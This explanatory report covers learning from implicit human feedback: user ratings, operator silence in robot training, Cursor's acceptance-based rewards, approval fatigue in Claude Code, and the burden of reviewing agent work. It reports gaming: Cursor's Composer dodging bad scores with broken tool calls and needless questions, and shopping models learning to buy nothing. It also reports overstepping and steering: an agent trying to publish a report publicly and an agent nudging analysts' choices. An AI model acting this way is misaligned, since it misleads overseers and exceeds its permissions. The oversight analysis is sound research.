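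Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the way researchers judge the results hides much of the benefit of user feedback. They asked a large and a small model to improve answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The large model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the small model in 53% and 26%. In cases where only the answer written with the complaint solved the problem, an AI judge that did not see the complaint preferred that answer only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

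AI judges also scored MT-Bench and WildBench, so they may have undervalued some corrections there. But the evidence from real conversations has weaknesses too. A revision can resolve a complaint without improving the whole answer, and human checks agreed only slightly with the AI's verdicts on whether the problem was solved. The experiment also tested revised answers rather than models trained on them. An AI model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that correction may not suit others who ask for one.

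### Thanks for a failed attempt

Polite users can make failures look like successes. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models shop for simulated users in an online store and trained them each night on the attempts that seemed successful. When Kongsilp selected the attempts by their true results, the average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week.

Kongsilp then had a separate model choose the attempts by reading users' reactions. In one case, a user wanted a pair of loafers, the shopping model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reading model gave this reaction the highest score. After one night, three of five shopping models trained on such readings had largely stopped buying anything, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3. Each of the three had learned from one to three polite goodbyes. An even earlier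 version of the reading model scored "I guess that'll do" as full praise, although the phrase suggests satisficing, or settling for something good enough.

An improved version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It wrongly classified only 1.0% of polite complaints and goodbyes as successes, down from 15.8%. Four of the next five shopping models scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though few of the attempts they learned from were failures. Kongsilp attributes the drop to a shortage of examples, since a strict reader discards most reactions.

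Interpreting users' reactions more accurately can't help when users don't know the result. In a customer-service test, simulated customers saw the conversation but couldn't see whether the system had made the change they wanted. The model that read their reactions interpreted them correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected were failures for which the customer had said thank you. Both experiments used very small models and simulated people, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers' reactions, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often real users thank a chatbot that has failed.

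### The case for user ratings

Despite these problems, users know things that paid raters don't, because they bring real tasks, can judge whether an answer suits their situation, and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Han and colleagues argue that paid raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. In their data, new users who gave a larger share of Love reactions or thumbs up on their first day were more likely to be active the following week. This suggests the clicks reflect more than a passing mood, though people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

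User feedback has also helped developers find and correct mistakes. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, along with other labelled data, to make GPT-4 less likely to invent facts than its predecessor. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognized that the GPT-4o update had gone wrong.

Selective response matters less when a developer uses ratings to find individual errors. A thumbs down that leads an engineer to a wrong date in an answer is useful no matter how many other users stayed silent. But the developer has to know who did not click, and why, before concluding from a high share of thumbs up that a new version is better.

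## Robot operators and programmers whose silence counts as approval

When Meta trained a reward model on Love reactions, a message without a reaction counted as a negative example. Some robot developers make the opposite assumption. A person watches the robot and takes control only when something goes wrong, and training treats the robot's behavior the rest of the time as approved.

Teaching a robot only by intervening takes much less effort than other methods, though the person still has to stay alert. Demonstrations require the person to perform the task many times. In a method called DAgger, the person gives the right action for every situation the robot gets into, which is demanding and can be unsafe.

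### What a robot learns from interventions

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that uses the person's silence as well as their interventions, and *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021) extended it. The method assumes that the person has a region of acceptable behaviour in mind. While the robot stays inside that region, the person does nothing, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves it, the person takes over, brings the robot back and returns control.

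Spencer and colleagues deliberately aim for satisficing, or learning actions that are good enough. They argue that this takes much less feedback than learning the best action everywhere, which a robot can do only if someone advises it everywhere.

The algorithm gives a score, Q(s, a), to each pair of a situation s and an action a. Higher scores are worse, and the robot takes the action with the lowest score. Training fits the scores as closely as possible to the following constraints, where B is a fixed cutoff.

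| What the person does | How the algorithm treats it | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the robot alone | The robot's action was good enough | Q(s, a) ≤ B |
| Takes over | The robot's last actions were not good enough | Q(s, a) > B |
| Steers the robot back | The person's action was the best one available | Q(s, person's action) < Q(s, any other action) |

People intervene after a problem has started, so the developer also has to decide how much of the behaviour before the intervention to count as bad. In the driving experiments, the algorithm labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as not good enough.

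Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to make a sharp right turn. They compared it with copying full demonstrations and with a method that learns only from the takeovers and ignores the silence.

| Method | Steps driven by the person | Total steps until the car reliably avoided collisions | Jerkiness of the final driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | More than 1,680 | Not achieved in 1,680 | 0.0090 |
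| Takeovers only | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Takeovers and silence | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

When the car also learned from the person's silence, it needed twice as many steps in total to learn to avoid collisions as it did with takeovers alone. But it ended up driving much more smoothly, close to the person's own jerkiness of 0.0114. A car that learns only from takeovers trains mostly on abrupt recoveries, and nothing in its training rewards it for avoiding the situations that lead to them. In simulation, the method that used silence required less effort from the person and less driving in total.

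### Modelling the decision to intervene

An operator may notice a poor action and let it pass because stopping it isn't worth the trouble. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build this into their method. They give the example of a household robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is made of glass than if it is plastic, because a mistake would do more damage. In their model,

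P(intervene) = Φ(value of the person's own action − value the person expects from the robot's action − c),

where c depends on the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the person's action would be better by 1 unit, they intervene 84% of the time when c is 0 but only 16% of the time when c is 2. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of a good action when intervening takes more effort.

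The formula uses what the person expects the robot to do because, when the robot is moving, the person has to decide whether to intervene before seeing its action. MILE trains a model of this expectation together with the robot's own behaviour.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The arm succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of training with three attempts each, while methods that didn't model a person's decision to intervene hardly improved. MILE also did best or tied for best in four simulated tasks, but the simulated people used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, which favours MILE. In a more informative study with ten real people, participants intervened roughly 30 to 40% of the time, and MILE predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network or a rule that always predicted no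 intervention.

### When silence means that nobody noticed

A tired or distracted operator breaks the assumption behind both methods, because their silence may mean only that they were not looking.

Suppose a car drives along a wall and anything closer than 40 centimetres is unacceptable. Over 1,000 moments, the car's distance from the wall is spread evenly between 0 and 200 centimetres, so 200 of the moments are unacceptable. For simplicity, suppose also that the operator judges each moment separately and that training uses the majority label at each distance.

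| Operator | Interventions | Unacceptable moments recorded as good enough | Distance the car learns to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices everything | 200 | 0 | 40 cm |
| Notices only when the car is within 20 cm | 100 | 100 | 20 cm |
| Misses half at random | 100 | 100 | 40 cm if misses are just under half, none if they are just over |

The second operator overlooks mild problems, so the car learns to treat them as acceptable. If the car then drives equally often at every distance it has learned to accept, it spends 11% of its time too close to the wall, and the operator never intervenes. A developer who counts interventions would see them fall from 10% of moments to zero and conclude that the car had learned the task.

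If the operator misses half at random, every unacceptable distance gets about as many approvals as objections. If the operator misses more than half, more driving doesn't help, because approvals keep outnumbering objections. A developer who knew the operator missed half could still find the right boundary, because interventions jump from none to 50% at 40 centimetres.

Slow reactions have a similar effect. If the operator intervenes 20 steps after the trouble began and the algorithm labels only the last 15 steps as bad, the first five bad steps count as good enough.

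In simulations, Spencer and colleagues varied how bad the driving had to get before the operator intervened. An operator with a very high threshold hardly ever intervened, and the car failed to learn. One with a very low threshold did nearly all the driving, so the car made few mistakes to learn from. In another simulation, a neural network decided when to intervene and often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations. This inconsistency limited how well the car could ever drive. The study did not test distracted people, and its human operator had trained to intervene very consistently.

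MILE's effort term, c, doesn't solve the problem. If c is 2 and an operator misses half of what the robot does, they stop even a disastrous action only half the time. The formula gives a 50% chance of intervention when the person's action is better than the robot's by exactly 2 units, so training would treat the disaster as a moderate mistake. Korkmaz and Bıyık also assume that people predict the robot's behaviour accurately, but someone who trusts the robot too much will stay silent more often than its behaviour warrants.

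People may also watch a robot less closely after correcting it. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that a person might assume the robot won't make the same mistake twice. If they stop watching for that mistake, their silence will count as evidence that the robot no longer makes it.

A developer can find out how much an operator misses by having someone carefully review recordings of randomly chosen periods when the operator gave no feedback, much as Sporring proposes for the unmarked regions of images. The operator's behaviour may also help to separate approval from tolerance. *Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) combines deliberate feedback with non-verbal signs. Someone making a pizza with a robot might not press a "bad job" button when the robot hands them the cheese too early, but they might roll their eyes and put the cheese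 aside.

### Training on accepted code

Programmers who use AI also give feedback in passing. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts what the programmer will do next and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

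In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only if there is at least a 25% chance that the programmer will accept it. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their responses and begins the next round of training within about two hours.

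The model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of coding. The improvement came mainly from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, so they had less to read.

The reward depends on what the programmer thinks in the second or two before pressing a key. Suppose programmers accept 20% of suggestions that are correct but look unfamiliar, and 60% of those that look right but fail on rare inputs. A correct suggestion then earns −0.05 on average and a faulty one 0.35, so training favours the faulty one. The programmer may discover the fault weeks later, after the reward has already changed the model.

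RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method that treats silence as rejection. It records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes some other edit. If someone spends fifteen seconds checking a suggestion before accepting it, the system has already recorded a rejection. The rule therefore favours suggestions that people can judge quickly.

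Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, according to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*. Composer is Cursor's coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks in many steps, editing files and running commands. According to daily.dev's summary, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

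Checking whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than checking whether someone accepted it, because faults have time to appear. But code can also stay because nobody has looked at it again, so this measure still partly counts silence as approval. Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work, by producing broken tool calls and by asking unnecessary questions to put off edits.

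### How closely people check an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* likewise says that Cursor's users stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

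If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 97% of them, so a high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. To measure care, a researcher has to know which commands were dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes such a test. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

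The automatic check missed 116 commands, and people caught six of those, so the two together would have done hardly better than the check alone. If a developer had trained an agent on the testers' answers, 910 dangerous commands would have gone into the training data as approved.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop could be due to tiredness or to having learned that every earlier request was harmless. Anthropic doesn't state that it chose the timing at random, so testers who reached 50 requests may also have been hastier from the start.

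Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The test probably overstates how careless people are in their own work, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not destroy anything they valued. Still, the commands were obviously harmful enough that a tester who read them would likely have objected.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their tasks may explain some of the gap.

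Many people avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A plan usually comes before the work starts and involves choices the user cares about, so it is more worth reading than another routine command. Rejecting a plan may also just be how users ask for a change.

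### From approving each step to watching

Experienced users may have found a sensible way to divide their attention. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of a study from February 2026, reports that as people get used to Claude Code, they tend to stop reviewing each action and let it run, intervening when needed. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

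Someone who works this way, like the operator of Spencer and colleagues' car, says nothing while the agent does well enough and steps in when it doesn't. This can be a good use of attention. If nearly all commands are harmless, stopping to approve each one wastes time the person could spend following the overall direction of the work, where mistakes may be easier to spot.

The figures are consistent with that account but don't prove it. A user who approves every command can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user who has turned off approval requests can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise even if both kinds of user were equally attentive. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cautions that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the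 shift may be people changing the settings to suit a preference they already had. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Interruptions have the same limitation as corrections to a machine's labels. An interruption rate of 9% doesn't show how many turns went wrong, because the rate also depends on how many of those turns users noticed.

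Watching also works only when harm builds up slowly enough for someone to stop it. An operator can steer a drifting car back to the middle of the road, and a programmer can interrupt an agent that is rewriting the wrong file. But no one can interrupt a command that deletes a database in a fraction of a second, so a person has to approve actions like that beforehand.

People may accept an agent's choices even when they are following the work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned the agent to favour one of the options, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. That random preference gave no information about which option was better. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts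 were not necessarily careless. But a developer who treated their agreement as evidence of what experts prefer would mostly be recording the agent's suggestion.

### Why longer tasks take more effort to review

Agents now produce more work than people can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026, agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees outside technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They call human attention the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of their session time waiting for a person.

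Waiting agents pressure people to approve things quickly, but an idle agent is not necessarily a loss. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Tasks are also getting longer. METR, an evaluation organization, rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. It originally found that the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

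Suppose reviewing takes a tenth as long as doing the work by hand. A one-hour task then takes six minutes to review, and a task that would take a skilled person three eight-hour days takes 2.4 hours to review. An agent can work much faster than a person, so three of these longer tasks could easily arrive on the same day, and reviewing them would take 7.2 hours.

The proportion may not stay at a tenth, either. Someone who writes code over several days remembers why they made each choice, while a reviewer has to infer those reasons from the result. Choices also affect each other. A set of 10 changes contains 45 pairs that might conflict, and a set of 100 contains 4,950. The reviewer has to know which pairs are related, even though most aren't.

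A developer also learns very little from approval of a long task. Suppose a task involves 200 decisions and the agent gets each one right 99.5% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes the task without error only 37% of the time. If the reviewer accepts a flawed task, training rewards all 200 decisions, including the wrong ones. If the reviewer rejects it without explaining, training discourages about 199 good decisions along with the bad one.

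AI systems may improve more slowly at the work that most needs a person's judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. It is hard to check automatically whether an evaluation is useful, so someone has to read them all.

### Tests, summaries and samples

Reviewers can save effort by checking evidence about the work instead of the work itself. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes how programmers who hand whole tasks to an agent increasingly rely on evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests, screenshots and steps for reproducing a result. A test takes seconds to run and checks the hundredth change as thoroughly as the first.

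But tests cover only what someone thought to test. If the agent misunderstands the request and writes its own tests, they will probably contain the same misunderstanding. Training can make this worse. After Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing simple tests, people approved more of its faulty programs. It is safer if the person who requested the work writes some of the tests, or at least the examples of correct results, before the agent starts.

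A summary can reduce hours of reading to a few minutes, but a reviewer who relies on it misses whatever it leaves out, including any mistake the agent didn't notice. A summary can also steer the reader towards the agent's preferred option, and the analysts' 86% suggests that such steering works. A useful summary would list the decisions the agent made, the alternatives it rejected and any action it can't undo, with a link to the evidence for each. A plan summarizes the work before it starts, when changing direction takes the least effort.

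Automatic checks can handle routine commands and leave the unusual ones to people. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous, and an automatic check sends people 9 of them along with 100 harmless ones. A user would then see 109 requests instead of 10,000, and about 8% of them would be dangerous instead of 0.1%, so people would have much more reason to read each one. But the tenth dangerous command would run without anyone seeing it, and a developer should not record it as approved by a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

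Sampled review means checking a random selection of the work thoroughly instead of skimming all of it. If a programmer has accepted 200 changes, then closely examines 20 of them and finds 3 faulty, the best estimate of the fault rate for the whole set is 15%. With so few checks, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The AI's developer also gets 20 careful judgments, which may be more useful for training than 200 quick approvals. Random selection matters because reviewers who choose for themselves tend to pick changes that already look suspicious or are easy to read.

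A random sample measures how often the agent goes wrong but prevents little of the damage. If one of the 200 changes would delete customers' data, a sample of 20 misses it 90% of the time. The reviewer therefore needs to check every irreversible change and can sample the rest.
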